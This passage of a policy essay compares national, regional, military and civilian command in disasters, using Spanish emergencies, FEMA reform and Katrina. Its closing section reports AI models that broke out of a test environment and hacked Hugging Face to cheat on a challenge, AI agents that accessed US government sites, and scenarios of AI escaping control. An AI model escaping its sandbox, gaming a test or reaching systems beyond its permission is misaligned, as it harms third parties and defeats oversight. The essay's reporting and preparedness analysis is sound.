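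Premise 2 would also change what officials do before they run out of resources. If the supplier always took command, a mayor or governor would lose some authority by asking for help, so one who wanted to stay in charge would have a reason to delay. After Katrina, three governors refused to put their troops under one general, which suggests that this reason is real. Under the Spanish rule, a region can ask for soldiers and keep control. It also keeps the legal liability, because whichever authority directs the emergency must pay for damage done by national units that come to help. That gives a nervous regional government some reason to hand over both control and liability.

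### How Spain decides who directs

Spain grades emergencies from 0 to 3. At level 0, officials monitor a threat that has done little or no damage. At level 1, the authority in charge can cope with its own resources and those already assigned to its plan. At level 2, the region still directs the response but can call on other governments for more resources. Level 3 is an emergency of national interest, in which the Interior Minister takes over and controls all national, regional and local resources in the affected area.

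What moves an emergency from 2 to 3 is therefore a change of director. National resources can arrive at either level. The law gives three grounds for the change:

- the emergency requires a state of alarm or one of the other exceptional regimes in the constitution;
- it affects several regions, needs resources from beyond them, and so makes it necessary to coordinate different governments;
- its actual or foreseeable size requires national direction.

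The last ground is nearly circular because it allows national direction whenever national direction is needed. Quadra-Salcedo Janini reads it as an application of subsidiarity. In practice, the minister has wide discretion. A region may ask for a declaration, or the minister may make one without a request after informing the region. Quadra-Salcedo Janini argues that courts could hardly ever overturn the minister's decision because it is a political judgement made under threat of irreparable harm.

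Even under the first ground, a regional politician could be left in command. A state of alarm, one of Spain's constitutional emergency powers, puts all civil authorities in the area under the national government, but if only one region is affected, the government can delegate that authority to the region's president.

### Valencia, October 2024

The flood came from a *dana*, a pocket of cold air high in the atmosphere that can cause torrential rain. It killed 235 people and did billions of euros of damage. On 29 October the Valencian government declared level 2, first in two districts, the Ribera Alta and Ribera Baja, and later in the whole province. It also asked for the Military Emergencies Unit that day. The regional councillor for justice and the interior directed the response from a joint operations centre, where the national government's delegate in the region sat with her on the steering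 committee.

The Valencian government never asked for a national declaration. The Interior Minister could have made one that day without being asked, but did not. Regional law also allowed the region's president to take over command from the councillor by declaring a "catastrophic emergency".

Most of the later criticism concerned a mobile phone alert that went out at 20:11, which critics considered far too late. It was sent through Spain's ES-Alert system, which warns every mobile phone in an area with a message and a loud tone that sounds even if the phone is on silent.

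This failure doesn't fit the capacity argument well. Sending the alert earlier required someone with the authority to send it to decide sooner, not extra boats, soldiers or money. A national director might have done so, but would first have had to take over, read the same reports from the weather agency and the river authority, and reach a different decision before the evening. That was possible, but nothing in the record makes it likely. Andrés Martín (2025), in *Cooperación y Coordinación Intergubernamental en la Gestión de Emergencias*, an undergraduate dissertation based on official documents and press reports, blames poor preparation, slow activation of protocols, bad communication between institutions and conflicts over their powers. This is weak evidence, but if the last two problems were serious, a mid-afternoon change of director could have made them worse.

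Quadra-Salcedo Janini concludes that regional and national direction would both have been lawful, and that the outcome depended on the ability of whoever was in charge. He plays on the Spanish word *competencia*, which means both legal power and skill. His conclusion seems a little hasty, because the level of government affects how much practice a director gets. A national team will probably handle more large floods in a decade than any one region, while the regional team will know its own rivers better. We can't tell from the Valencian case alone which kind of experience matters more.

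The region also directed the recovery, with national money. The state provided a great deal of support without taking over. On 5 November the national cabinet declared the flooded area seriously affected by a civil protection emergency, which opened the way to grants, cheap loans, tax relief, and employment and social security measures.

### The blackout of April 2025

Six months later, on 28 April 2025, the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. Eight of Spain's 15 mainland regions asked the Interior Minister to declare an emergency of national interest in their territory, and he did so the same day. It was the first such declaration in Spain's history. The eight were Andalusia, Castilla-La Mancha, Extremadura, Galicia, La Rioja, Madrid, Murcia and Valencia. The other seven stayed in charge of their own response.

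Power was back by the end of that day. On 29 April the minister ended the emergency in the six regions that asked him to. Madrid and Extremadura had not asked, so he kept control there and ordered schools to resume classes on the 30th. That day both regions asked for their powers back, and he returned them in the evening.

The blackout provides little evidence on national command. Engineers at the grid operator and the power companies had to restore the supply, regardless of who directed civil protection. The most specific order on record from the period of national control concerned the school timetable. Comparing the eight regions that opted for national control with the other seven would be the closest thing to an experiment, but the regions were not assigned at random, and the emergency ended before their choice could make much difference.

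Still, the handover was quick, and the minister gave the powers back within two days, each time at the region's request. Critics of a national takeover often worry that the central government will keep the powers it borrows, but that did not happen here.

### The fires of August 2025

Wildfires burned more than 358,000 hectares of Spain in August 2025, mostly in the north-west, and made the year the worst on record. The fires affected Galicia, Castile and León, and Extremadura most. None of these regions asked for a national declaration, and the minister did not impose one. The regions directed the firefighting for days, with help from the national government, other regions and, through the European Union's Civil Protection Mechanism, several European countries.

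On paper, this was the strongest of the three cases for national direction. Several regions were burning at once and needed outside resources, which met two of the conditions in the second legal ground. Whether they needed central coordination was a matter of judgement.

The political row that followed was mainly about whether the national government had sent enough aircraft and crews, and hardly at all about whether it should have been in command. Quadra-Salcedo Janini sides with the national government on supply. It has water-bombing planes, helicopters and forest fire brigades, but in his view the law requires it to lend what it has, not to maintain any resources beyond the police and the armed forces. He argues that regions are mainly responsible for having enough firefighters, and that a region that has not invested cannot demand that everyone else do so on its behalf. This is a legal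 version of the earlier objection that the shortage is partly a choice.

| Event | Regions that asked for national direction | Decision | Who directed | Main complaint or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia flood, October 2024 | none | no declaration | Valencian government | alert sent at 20:11, after hours of flooding |
| Blackout, April 2025 | eight | declared the same day | Interior Minister in those eight | power back that day, control returned within two days |
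| Wildfires, August 2025 | none of the three worst hit | no declaration | regional governments | dispute over how much help the state sent |

In all three events the minister could have declared a national emergency without a request, but did so only when regions asked. Party politics doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way. The conservative People's Party, which was in opposition nationally, governed seven of the eight regions that asked for national direction. Galicia and Extremadura asked for it in April but not in August. Valencia did not ask during the flood but did during the blackout.

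One possible explanation is that regions keep control of work they know how to do. They have their own fire services, but none of them runs the national grid. Another is that the Valencia flood had frightened them. Quadra-Salcedo Janini links the requests of April 2025 to criticism of the regional response to the flood six months earlier. If he is right, the flood and the blackout are not two independent tests, because politicians handled the blackout with the flood in mind.

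### Why these cases say little about catastrophes

The Valencian government was still functioning on the night of the flood, as were the regional governments during the blackout and the fires. By the definitions used here, all three events were disasters at the regional level, though the flood was catastrophic for some towns. National command is easiest to defend when the authorities below can no longer direct anything, and none of these events tests that condition.

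More cases would not necessarily help. A comparison of disaster deaths across many countries could show whether those with strong regional governments lose fewer people, but such countries may also be richer or build safer houses. Most disasters on any list are ones that regional governments survive, so a handful of catastrophes would have little influence on the average.

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 disasters are ordinary and ten are catastrophes, and that regional leadership would save ten more lives than national leadership in each ordinary disaster but lose 500 more in each catastrophe. Overall, regional leadership would save 9,900 lives and lose 5,000, a net gain of 4.9 lives per event. Someone who looked only at that average would recommend regional leadership for every event, and would be wrong about the ten catastrophes. These figures are invented and could as easily be reversed. An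 average effect across disasters, in either direction, is poor evidence about catastrophes unless the study separates them from ordinary disasters.

The same problem arises in evaluating laws that give national leaders emergency powers. A government is more likely to use these powers in a bad disaster than in a mild one, so the death toll may reflect the severity of the disaster more than the effect of the powers. Adjusting for the strength of an earthquake or storm helps, but it doesn't account for things that instruments do not record, such as whether the mayor could still reach the fire brigade.

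Hurricane Katrina remains better evidence on this question than anything from Spain, because some local command did collapse during Katrina. But the federal failures in that disaster give little support to national command.

### Returning disasters to the American states

In 2025, Spanish politicians argued over when the national government should step in during emergencies, while in the United States the Trump administration was trying to withdraw the federal government from that role. "If they can't handle it, they shouldn't be governor," Trump said of state governors in June 2025, News From The States reported.

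He had created the FEMA Review Council that January. Its chairs, the secretaries of homeland security and defence, oversaw a plan to move disaster leadership away from Washington. CBS News, in *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*, reports that its 12 members were current and former officials and emergency managers, mainly from Republican-led states. The council approved its final report on 7 May 2026, about six months late. An earlier draft had proposed cutting FEMA's workforce by half, but the final version dropped that figure.

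The council thought the federal government had trained the public to expect too much of it. It called the expectation of a national response to every disaster a "misconception", as quoted in NOTUS's *Task Force Says FEMA Should Put States in Charge of Disaster Relief*. According to The Washington Times (2026), it also accused FEMA of holding up decisions and turning local disasters into national events too readily, but accepted that the country needs some national body to help overwhelmed states.

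This proposal would change command less than it seems to. State and local governments already stay in charge after FEMA arrives, as Michigan Public (2025) points out. The council took its motto from emergency managers' old saying about "locally executed" response, and StateScoop found experts who thought the motto described the existing system.

The larger change would be to supply. ICMA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Final Report*, a guide for the professional managers of American towns and counties, sets out the main proposals:

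- Washington would pay 50 to 75 per cent of the public costs of a declared disaster. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly*, puts the present share at 75 to 100 per cent.
- States would have to spend a minimum amount each year before asking for help, and damage would have to pass a higher threshold. The council expected about 16 fewer major disaster declarations a year.
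- States would receive money within 30 days under a formula using measurements such as wind speed or flood depth, in place of repayments for each project.
- States would take over emergency shelter from FEMA.
- Federal resources would concentrate on catastrophes that exceed state and local capacity.

A state that now pays $25 million of a $100 million repair bill would pay $50 million under the lowest federal share.

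In the final proposal on the list, the council accepted premise 1, agreeing that some events are too big for the states and that federal help should be ready for them. But it rejected premise 2, since even in those events FEMA would focus on coordination and support and would not lead operations. Kevin Guthrie, a council member who runs Florida's emergency agency, described the federal government as having a "supporting role, not a supplanting role".

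For ordinary disasters, though, the council relied on something like the reverse of premise 2. The capacity argument moves leadership up to the level of government that has the resources, whereas the council would leave leadership with the states and make them provide more of the resources. Both positions depend on the assumption that leadership and resources belong at the same level, but Spain's level 2 shows that they can be separated.

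Most of the council's critics objected to this part. *Trump's Plan to Push FEMA's Role to the States* (Labowitz, Martinez-Diaz and Goh, 2025) warned almost a year before the report that many states could not manage their own recovery without federal help. Florida, one of the best-prepared states, relied on more than $5.5 billion of federal money after Hurricane Irma in 2017. The council allowed two to three years for the transition, which the Federation of American Scientists called unrealistic, partly because some legislatures, including Texas's, meet only every two years. Mattson, writing for the National Association of Counties in *FEMA review council releases final report recommending sweeping changes*, saw the greatest danger for small and rural counties if their states failed to make up for lost federal help. That could happen if legislatures approve less than governors request, as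 in Tennessee, where the governor asked for $100 million for a state recovery fund and legislators approved $44.2 million.

The council had some support from people with no interest in shrinking FEMA. The Congressional Research Service notes that both FEMA and government auditors had found the damage thresholds too low. The National Emergency Management Association, whose members include the states' emergency directors, broadly backed the aims of simpler programmes and faster payment. A state also has less reason to save for moderate disasters if it knows that Washington will pay for them.

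The payment formula is harder to defend as it stands. One example in the council's report ties the amount to a hurricane's category, which measures only wind. The Federation of American Scientists cites Ike in 2008 and Harvey in 2017 as storms whose surge or rain did damage that the wind speed would not have predicted. Under such a formula, a storm could count as modest even if it flooded half of a state's coast.

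A formula would at least limit discretion. Discretion is a weak point in the case for national allocation, which assumes that a national body will distribute resources according to need. The president has the final say on disaster declarations, and Associated Press' *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid and denying Democratic states* (2026) found that approvals had slowed and that Democratic-led states were refused more often. This difference doesn't establish a motive, since the requests may also have differed. Republicans accused the Biden administration of the opposite bias after the 2024 hurricanes. But a Wyoming official told News From The States that the federal government had never really explained why it refused a request, and without reasons nobody can check whether need determined the decision. Brown (2026), in *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*,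 describes states that no longer know what support they can count on. These states can't rely on the national reserve or easily justify the cost of replacing it.

Federal and state officials both told GAO, Congress's audit office, that states would need time to prepare for any change. The federal officials added that some catastrophes will always require federal support, even in the best-equipped states. They mentioned "financial or other support" and FEMA's role in coordinating federal agencies, but did not argue for federal command.

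Most of the council's larger proposals need legislation that Congress has not passed. Meanwhile, some of the administration's actions do not obviously help states take over. *Trump's FEMA Abandons Programs to Prepare Americans for Disaster* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in September 2025 FEMA closed the division that taught the public to prepare for disasters. David Richardson, who ran the agency for part of 2025, told NPR that the administration had given up on abolishing it (Hersher, 2026, *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*). In November 2026 he described a leaked FEMA memorandum with a plan to wind down routine disaster assistance within six months. In *Last Chance*, a Newsweek opinion piece, he supports the aim but expects the plan to fail, because officials fear the headlines that staff cuts would bring and states have grown used to federal money.

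## Should the national lead be a security body or a civilian one?

If an area hit by a catastrophe can no longer direct its own rescue, or several areas need the same crews, a national body has to take over part of the command. According to premise 3, the national body with the resources for this is a security body. Even if premise 3 is true, a security body may not be the best one to lead, but security bodies have several things that civilian agencies usually lack.

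### What security bodies can offer

Armed forces employ large numbers of trained people, including doctors and cooks, and keep aircraft and fuel. After Hurricane Katrina, Paul McHale, the assistant secretary of defence for homeland defence, told senators that his department had coordinated the support of 72,000 service members, 293 helicopters, 68 aeroplanes and 23 ships (Gereski, 2006, *The Department of Defense as Lead Federal Agency*). The 72,000 probably includes the National Guard.

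FEMA had about 2,500 full-time employees at the time. When Congress approved $62 billion for relief, the agency had roughly fifty people to handle the buying, according to Roberts's *Private Choices, Public Harms*, a history of American disaster agencies. The Defense Department, by contrast, processed a FEMA request for $1 billion of help within 24 hours.

Intelligence agencies have skills that few emergency agencies have. After Hurricane Katrina, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplied overhead images of the damage, and the National Security Agency, which normally intercepts foreign communications, helped families find missing relatives.

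Security officials also tend to have easy access to the head of government. A national security adviser works a few doors from the president, whereas FEMA's director in 2005 answered to a cabinet secretary. GAO had recommended since 1993 that one person, directly accountable to the president, should lead and coordinate the federal response to a major catastrophe. It repeated the recommendation after Katrina because officials had put nobody in overall charge before the storm, despite clear warnings from the National Hurricane Center (findings reproduced in VPM's *Clear and Decisive Leadership*, 2006).

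Finally, defence ministries are used to planning for events that have never happened. American disaster management partly grew out of this habit. In 1948 Russell Hopley, who ran the federal office for civil defence planning, proposed an organisation to protect civilians from an attack on American cities. He also wanted it to help in natural disasters, even if no war ever came. Roberts traces the federal government's permanent role in disasters to that proposal.

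A civilian agency can borrow most of these advantages, such as helicopters and satellite pictures, without handing over command. Access to the president depends on reporting lines, and under Carter, FEMA reported directly to the president. The armed forces also didn't have all the useful equipment. The Forest Service had the largest civilian store of radios in the United States, and it still had radios to spare while responders along the Gulf Coast could not talk to each other. The habit of planning is harder to borrow because it depends on how an organisation's staff spend their time.

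### Planning for events without precedent

In 2021 Sevilla Molina and colleagues interviewed officials at six Spanish civil protection bodies, two at each level of government. The officials wanted to be ready for the unexpected in general but had little interest in any particular event that had not happened before. Spanish law lists the risks that need special plans, and adding a risk means changing the rules. Regions may write extra plans, but the Madrid region wrote its plans for terrorist attacks and pandemics only after crises of each kind. The head of civil protection in Seville said emergency plans have historically followed a catastrophe.

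Sevilla, García and Aristizábal also published an English summary of the project. In a discussion below it, one of the interviewers gave a personal opinion that the officials had "no patience for hypotheticals" and that they considered planning ahead nearly useless for risks that do not recur.

This evidence is thin because it comes from six interviews and one person's impression of them. There are also exceptions. Spain has a plan for tsunamis, although officials cite the eighteenth-century Lisbon earthquake as a precedent. The head of the national directorate estimated that two thirds of its effort went into preparation. He also raised the danger of a solar storm disabling the power grid, but he expected general plans to cover it.

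The interviews would support premise 3 if Spain's security bodies had shown more interest in such risks, but the Military Emergencies Unit, one of the six organisations interviewed, generally did not consider risks it had not planned for. Its lieutenant colonel, Juan Esteban Rodas, said the unit's year was already full of training for its usual emergencies, though he thought it could adapt quickly to others. The reluctance may therefore be typical of emergency responders, whether military or civilian. The interviewer acknowledged that Spain's national security staff may think differently, but the project did not cover them.

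Military planners don't automatically focus on disasters at home, either. GAO found that the Defense Department's disaster plans before Katrina lacked detail. GAO had already identified some of the resulting problems, such as slow damage assessments, after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. *Insurrection Act Restored* (Beckler, 2008), a monograph by an Army National Guard major, describes similar gaps at US Northern Command, which the government created in 2002 partly to support civil authorities. When Katrina struck in 2005, another command sent many of the federal forces, and the Army had no career specialism in homeland security.

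A civilian body can plan for unprecedented events if that is its job. NASA, a civilian agency, watches for asteroids that might hit the Earth, and in 2022 it successfully changed a small asteroid's orbit in a test by crashing a spacecraft into it. Having planners who aren't pulled away each summer to fight fires probably matters most. Defence ministries employ many such planners, which is a good reason to borrow some of them. Gereski proposed that the military post full-time planners to FEMA's offices.

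### The proposal to put the Defense Department in charge

In September 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress to consider a larger role for the armed forces in catastrophes. Gereski understood this to include possibly replacing DHS with the Defense Department as the lead federal agency. Bush thought that some disasters might be so large that only the military had the equipment and training to respond, which is close to premise 3.

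The proposal faced several legal obstacles. The Constitution leaves the states mainly responsible for their residents' health and safety. Under the Stafford Act, the president generally needs a governor's request before sending federal forces to a disaster. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars federal troops from civilian law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. National Guard members may enforce the law while they serve under a governor, but they can lose that power if the president takes control of them.

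These obstacles were smaller than they seemed. A task force of the American Bar Association concluded that the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 had not stopped troops from doing important work after Katrina. Military lawyers at Northern Command thought the president already had enough authority to take control if state leaders could not contain a crisis. The Insurrection Act, for instance, is an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act and lets the president use troops to restore order. The difficulty was political, because any president would be reluctant to invoke a law with that name against a governor whose state had just flooded. The task force suggested renaming it.

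Bush tried to get around the problem by putting all the troops under one general. The White House offered to make the federal commander, Lieutenant General Russel Honoré, a member of the Louisiana National Guard as well, so that he could command both forces while answering to both the president and Governor Blanco. She declined on 3 September. McHale later told senators that this arrangement could work at a planned event, such as a summit, but not in a crisis, when president and governor might disagree. He seems to have been too pessimistic. In 2011 Congress made these "dual-status" commanders the usual arrangement when federal and Guard troops work together at home, and several states used them during Hurricane Sandy the next year.

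Supporters of a military lead argued that it would be faster and would replace a muddle of agencies with a single chain of command. Honoré's brisk manner in New Orleans had also reassured a frightened public. Many mayors liked the idea of getting military help without going through their governor, but the governors did not. In one poll, only two of 38 governors supported more federal involvement in catastrophes, and Jeb Bush said that federalising the response "would be a disaster as bad as Katrina".

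McHale himself pointed out that soldiers would need different training, equipment and legal powers to become first responders. Gereski feared that the new role would distract soldiers from fighting terrorism abroad and let the civilian agencies decline. She wanted the government to rebuild those agencies.

Much of this dispute was about Washington's power over the states rather than the choice between soldiers and civilians. One Northern Command lawyer whom Gereski interviewed noted that a federal takeover raises the same constitutional problem whether FEMA, DHS or the Defense Department carries it out. Three objections applied to the military in particular: Americans might resent soldiers more than civilian officials, federal troops faced limits on police work, and the armed forces might be needed elsewhere. The last was already a problem. Smart Cities Dive reported that four out of five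 Guard members had served overseas since 2001 and much of their heavy equipment was still there.

The administration soon retreated. Its February 2006 review rejected the idea that the country could simply "let the Department of Defense do it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Reports Lessons From Katrina*. The reviewers said the military might lead in extraordinary cases, such as a nuclear incident or several simultaneous terrorist attacks that caused a breakdown in civil society. David Heyman, a security analyst in Washington, complained that nobody had said what conditions would put the military in charge instead of DHS.

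Congress never made the Defense Department the lead agency, but in October 2006 it amended the Insurrection Act. The amendment let the president use troops to restore order after a natural disaster, epidemic, terrorist attack or "other condition" if he decided that a state could not do so itself. According to Smart Cities Dive, the governors had already defeated a broader plan to let the president take control of the National Guard without invoking the Act. All fifty governors then asked Congress to repeal the amendment, and it did so in January 2008, before any president had used it.

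Beckler thought the repeal wise, though as a Guard officer he belonged to an organisation with a stake in the matter. The repeal is better evidence of the governors' influence than of how well the Defense Department would have led, because nobody tried putting it in charge. The debate did lead the department to post ten colonels to FEMA's ten regions as full-time coordinating officers, much as Gereski had suggested.

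### Soldiers and the pandemic

During COVID-19, security bodies worked on a problem that few of their members understood. Spain activated its Military Emergencies Unit on 15 March 2020, the day after declaring a state of alarm. The unit's first task was to show the public how serious the situation was. Its soldiers then disinfected critical infrastructure and care homes, helped undertakers cope, moved patients, and set up shelters and field hospitals.

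Sevilla and colleagues had the impression that the unit lacked expertise in pandemics. Its orders were to disinfect hospitals and other public places, and it kept doing so after it had become obvious that the virus was airborne and that disinfection helped little. Health authorities around the world had also overestimated the danger of contaminated surfaces, and the unit was following instructions rather than leading, so this was not a failure of military leadership. But it shows that a disciplined force with no expertise of its own can go on doing the wrong job efficiently, and would need someone else to tell it to stop if it were in charge.

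The civilian side did not do especially well either. Civil protection officials did almost nothing until the state of alarm, because they regarded pandemics as the health ministry's business. Once they had orders, they acted promptly and set up committees that included public health experts, but they had to work out during the emergency which experts to call.

The US military had more success in Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's programme, announced in May 2020, to develop, make and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. The health and defence departments ran it together. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, was the chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna, who had run the Army's supply organisation, was chief operating officer. The government paid companies to manufacture vaccines before it knew whether they worked. Army contracting staff handled many of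 the agreements, and Perna's team planned deliveries. The civilian Food and Drug Administration decided whether each vaccine was safe and effective enough to use, and it authorised the first one in December, seven months after the announcement.

The soldiers in Operation Warp Speed already knew how to buy in bulk, keep to a timetable and move fragile cargo, and these tasks are much the same for vaccines as for other military supplies. They did not have to judge the science, so they did not need the scientific expertise that was missing in Spain. The programme is good evidence that military logistics can help in a health emergency when civilians make the medical decisions.

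Operation Warp Speed is weaker evidence for a military lead. Slaoui and Perna shared the leadership, private firms carried most of the doses, and states decided which clinics and hospitals received them. The programme also had billions of dollars and a promising vaccine technology, so it is hard to tell how much difference the Army made.

The final stage went badly at first. In December Perna apologised to governors after states learned they would get fewer doses than his team had led them to expect. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year. By then they had shipped about 12 million doses, but fewer than three million people had received one. Pharmacies, hospitals and county health departments had to give the injections, and national logistics could not make up for the staff shortages many of them faced.

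### Competing missions and secrecy

An organisation that handles both attacks and natural hazards may neglect the natural hazards. FEMA is the best-documented case. Roberts reports that around 1990 it devoted about 38 per cent of its staff and 27 per cent of its budget (excluding the disaster relief fund) to national security emergencies. Official inquiries into its poor response to Hurricane Andrew mainly blamed its national security division for setting policies that hampered disaster relief. James Lee Witt, who became director in 1993, shrank the division and concentrated on natural disasters, and FEMA's reputation improved greatly. After 2001 new leaders reorganised the agency around terrorism, and its capacity had deteriorated by the time Hurricane Katrina struck.

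This evidence is more persuasive than a comparison between two countries would be, because the same agency improved and then declined. But the agency's staffing changed along with its security mission. Witt cut the number of political appointees and had many managers with long careers in disaster work, and his successors reversed both policies. Better managers may explain as much of the recovery as a smaller security division does.

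Defenders of a security role reply that it pays for equipment everyone can use. During the 1993 Midwest floods, for example, FEMA used mobile communications vehicles that it had previously reserved for national security programmes. This is a good reason to buy equipment with several uses, but it gives little support for letting security officials set the priorities, because the vehicles became available for floods only after those officials had lost influence.

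Any emergency body has to choose between missions. Rodas said that without more resources, his unit would have to give up old priorities to take on new ones. The worry about security bodies is that they will nearly always favor the same kind of mission.

Secrecy can also hinder disaster response. By the late 1980s FEMA had developed an advanced information system, but its political leaders would not allow its use in disasters because of national security concerns. The system would have been useful in 1989, when Hurricane Hugo and an earthquake in California brought more applications for help than the agency could handle. FEMA was also divided between employees who had security clearances and those who did not. Witt reduced the number of clearances by 40 per cent.

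Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from failures, as the Senate committee found when officials restricted its interviews about Katrina. Defenders of secrecy usually reply that some information has to stay secret, since a public list of a power grid's weakest points would help an attacker, and that inspectors with clearances can still check the work. GAO did audit the military's response to Katrina and published its criticisms.

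That reply works better for auditors than for everyone else who needs the lesson. Roberts cites a count of 1,607 organisations that responded to the attack on the World Trade Center, including 1,196 non-profit groups and 149 private firms. Few of them would have had anyone cleared to read a secret report. If a security body leads, it will probably need to publish a version of what it learns, and somebody outside it should check that this version is honest.

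### When a threat suspends ordinary politics

The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave this worry a theoretical basis in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argued that an issue becomes a security issue through a kind of persuasion they called securitisation. A speaker, often a political leader, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a nation or a way of life, and claims that the danger justifies breaking the normal rules. If the audience accepts the claim, officials can act with less debate, more secrecy and fewer legal limits than usual. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, because it is about how people come to treat an issue as a matter of survival.

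The authors generally preferred to keep issues within ordinary politics, where people can argue about costs and alternatives. The 2006 change to the Insurrection Act illustrates their concern imperfectly. Congress altered the balance between the president and governors through a provision in a 439-page defence bill. The governors objected, and Congress reversed the change through ordinary politics 15 months later. Beckler argued that lawmakers should have debated so large a question openly before voting.

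One reply is that ordinary politics can be disastrously slow, as it was in preparing New Orleans for a flood. Buzan and his co-authors accepted that treating something as a security threat is sometimes unavoidable. But a government can suspend normal rules without putting a security body in charge. Spain's first Covid-19 state of alarm, in 2020, confined most people to their homes, and the health minister had a central role in running it.

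The theory is therefore a better warning about emergency rhetoric than about soldiers. But the choice of lead still matters, because security officials are less used to bargaining with people the president cannot dismiss. Stockton (2009), in *Beyond the HSC/NSC Merger*, describes the effect on American states and cities after 2001. Bush created a Homeland Security Council in the White House to coordinate the federal agencies protecting the country from terrorism. Because state and local police, fire crews and health workers would do much of the work, his chief of staff promised their governments representatives on the council, but they never got them. Instead, some state and local officials joined an advisory panel, whose members Bush chose and which had no power over the council's decisions.

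After Katrina, DHS officials invited state and local representatives to help draft a new national response plan, then shut them out while making drastic revisions. DHS let the representatives back in when Congress planned hearings about it. The department also built a network for sharing information with states and cities without first agreeing on procedures with its future users, and the network failed. Associations of sheriffs, emergency managers and other local officials complained that federal policymaking was "top down".

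This contrasts with FEMA under Witt, when one state emergency manager said of the agency's staff, "They think like we do". Still, the contrast doesn't prove that security bodies must exclude local governments. DHS contains civilian agencies as well as security ones, and Stockton blamed the problem on the lack of any lasting arrangement for consultation. He wanted the president to choose state and local representatives from candidates nominated by their own associations. This would be difficult because the United States has over 80,000 state and local jurisdictions, and few have staff to spare for a job in Washington. He also warned that if the president merged the two White House councils, hurricanes and other domestic hazards might get less attention than foreign crises. To prevent this, he proposed a deputy adviser with direct access to the president.

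### Powers that outlast the emergency

A government that gives a security body exceptional powers may find it hard to take them back. Officials get used to the powers, and nobody wants to be blamed for ending them if an attack follows. US President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it.

The Iranian emergency mainly supports economic sanctions, however, and the Treasury runs those. Civilian leaders can also overreach in a domestic crisis. In October 2020 the Spanish government declared another state of alarm over COVID-19 and put the regional presidents in charge of many restrictions. Parliament then extended it by six months in a single step. The Constitutional Court later ruled both the long extension and the delegation unconstitutional. By contrast, Spain's Interior Minister returned control to the regions within two days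 of the 2025 blackout. In these cases, how long the powers lasted seems to have depended more on deadlines and on who could end them than on which body used them.

But a security body can start to rely on a new power before anyone uses it. Beckler describes a Northern Command plan for civil disturbances that the defence secretary approved in March 2007, five months after Congress changed the Insurrection Act. The plan assumed that the president would probably take control of the National Guard in the affected states. Major General Timothy Lowenberg, who commanded Washington State's National Guard, told senators that the president's use of the new law was one of the plan's main assumptions. An expiry date would not fully solve this, because a command that trains for years to take over is likely to prepare less for assisting. Requiring it to practise under a governor's direction as well would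 help.

### Deciding who leads when nobody knows the cause

A security body has the best claim to lead when the task is to stop an enemy. Preventing an attack takes intelligence and police powers, and FEMA never had enough of either. Witt recognised this and did not object when the federal response plan gave the FBI responsibility for managing a terrorist crisis. FEMA kept the job of helping with the consequences, as it did after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. For the same reason, a security body may need wider command while attackers are still active and rescuers cannot work safely.

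This is much narrower than premise 3, and it doesn't resolve the difficulty Heyman raised. Suppose the power fails across three states. Engineers may need hours or days to find out whether the cause was a storm, a faulty component or an attack. If the military leads on attacks and a civilian agency leads on accidents, nobody will know who is in charge when it matters most.

As in the earlier example of the railway station bomb, security agencies can investigate while a civilian agency keeps hospitals and water supplies running. Beckler seems right that any law letting the military take over from the civilian agency should clearly define those rare exceptions. The conditions should be ones officials can check in the first hour, such as attackers still at large or a state government that nobody can reach. If the law instead said "extraordinary scope", the sort of phrase the 2006 review used,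 officials would argue about who was in charge, and hospital generators could run out of fuel in the meantime.

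## How AI catastrophes differ from floods and earthquakes

Premise 4 is that AI could cause catastrophes that state, regional and local authorities could not handle alone. Researchers cannot test this against past cases, as they can with hurricanes, because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. The evidence so far consists of smaller incidents and informed guesses about more capable systems.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure (AI Safety Newsletter, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said its own models had carried out the attack. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI had given the models a hacking challenge to solve before their release. The models broke out of their closed test environment and into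 Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the challenge. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from a Washington think tank on security policy, points out that no human directed them.

In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had accessed some data from US government websites (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, 2026). Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* that the agents had targeted the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education.

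None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and Hugging Face's attackers sought only a test score. But the incidents show that AI systems can break into other organisations' computers without being told to. People can also misuse AI deliberately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) warns that AI makes existing dangers worse, including large-scale cyberattacks and the spread of biological and nuclear weapons. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, the RAND study that followed the 2022 Act, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) did not count AI among the risks they expected to stay constant.

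Premise 4 seems reasonable, since it claims only that AI *could* cause such catastrophes. It is less certain that a particular AI catastrophe would overwhelm local and regional authorities. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event that kills or injures people, or destroys property, on at least the scale of a major natural disaster. An event could do that much harm while local emergency services, such as fire stations, kept working.

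### Three scenarios

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, made one of the earlier attempts to work through AI emergencies in detail. They imagined an AI system escaping human control, a foreign state stealing a powerful model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), and users of a publicly released model developing biological weapons. For each, they asked whether the US government could detect the threat, inform the right officials and respond in time. They chose plausible scenarios but did not estimate how likely they were. The three scenarios below are similar, with a cyberattack on infrastructure in place of the theft.

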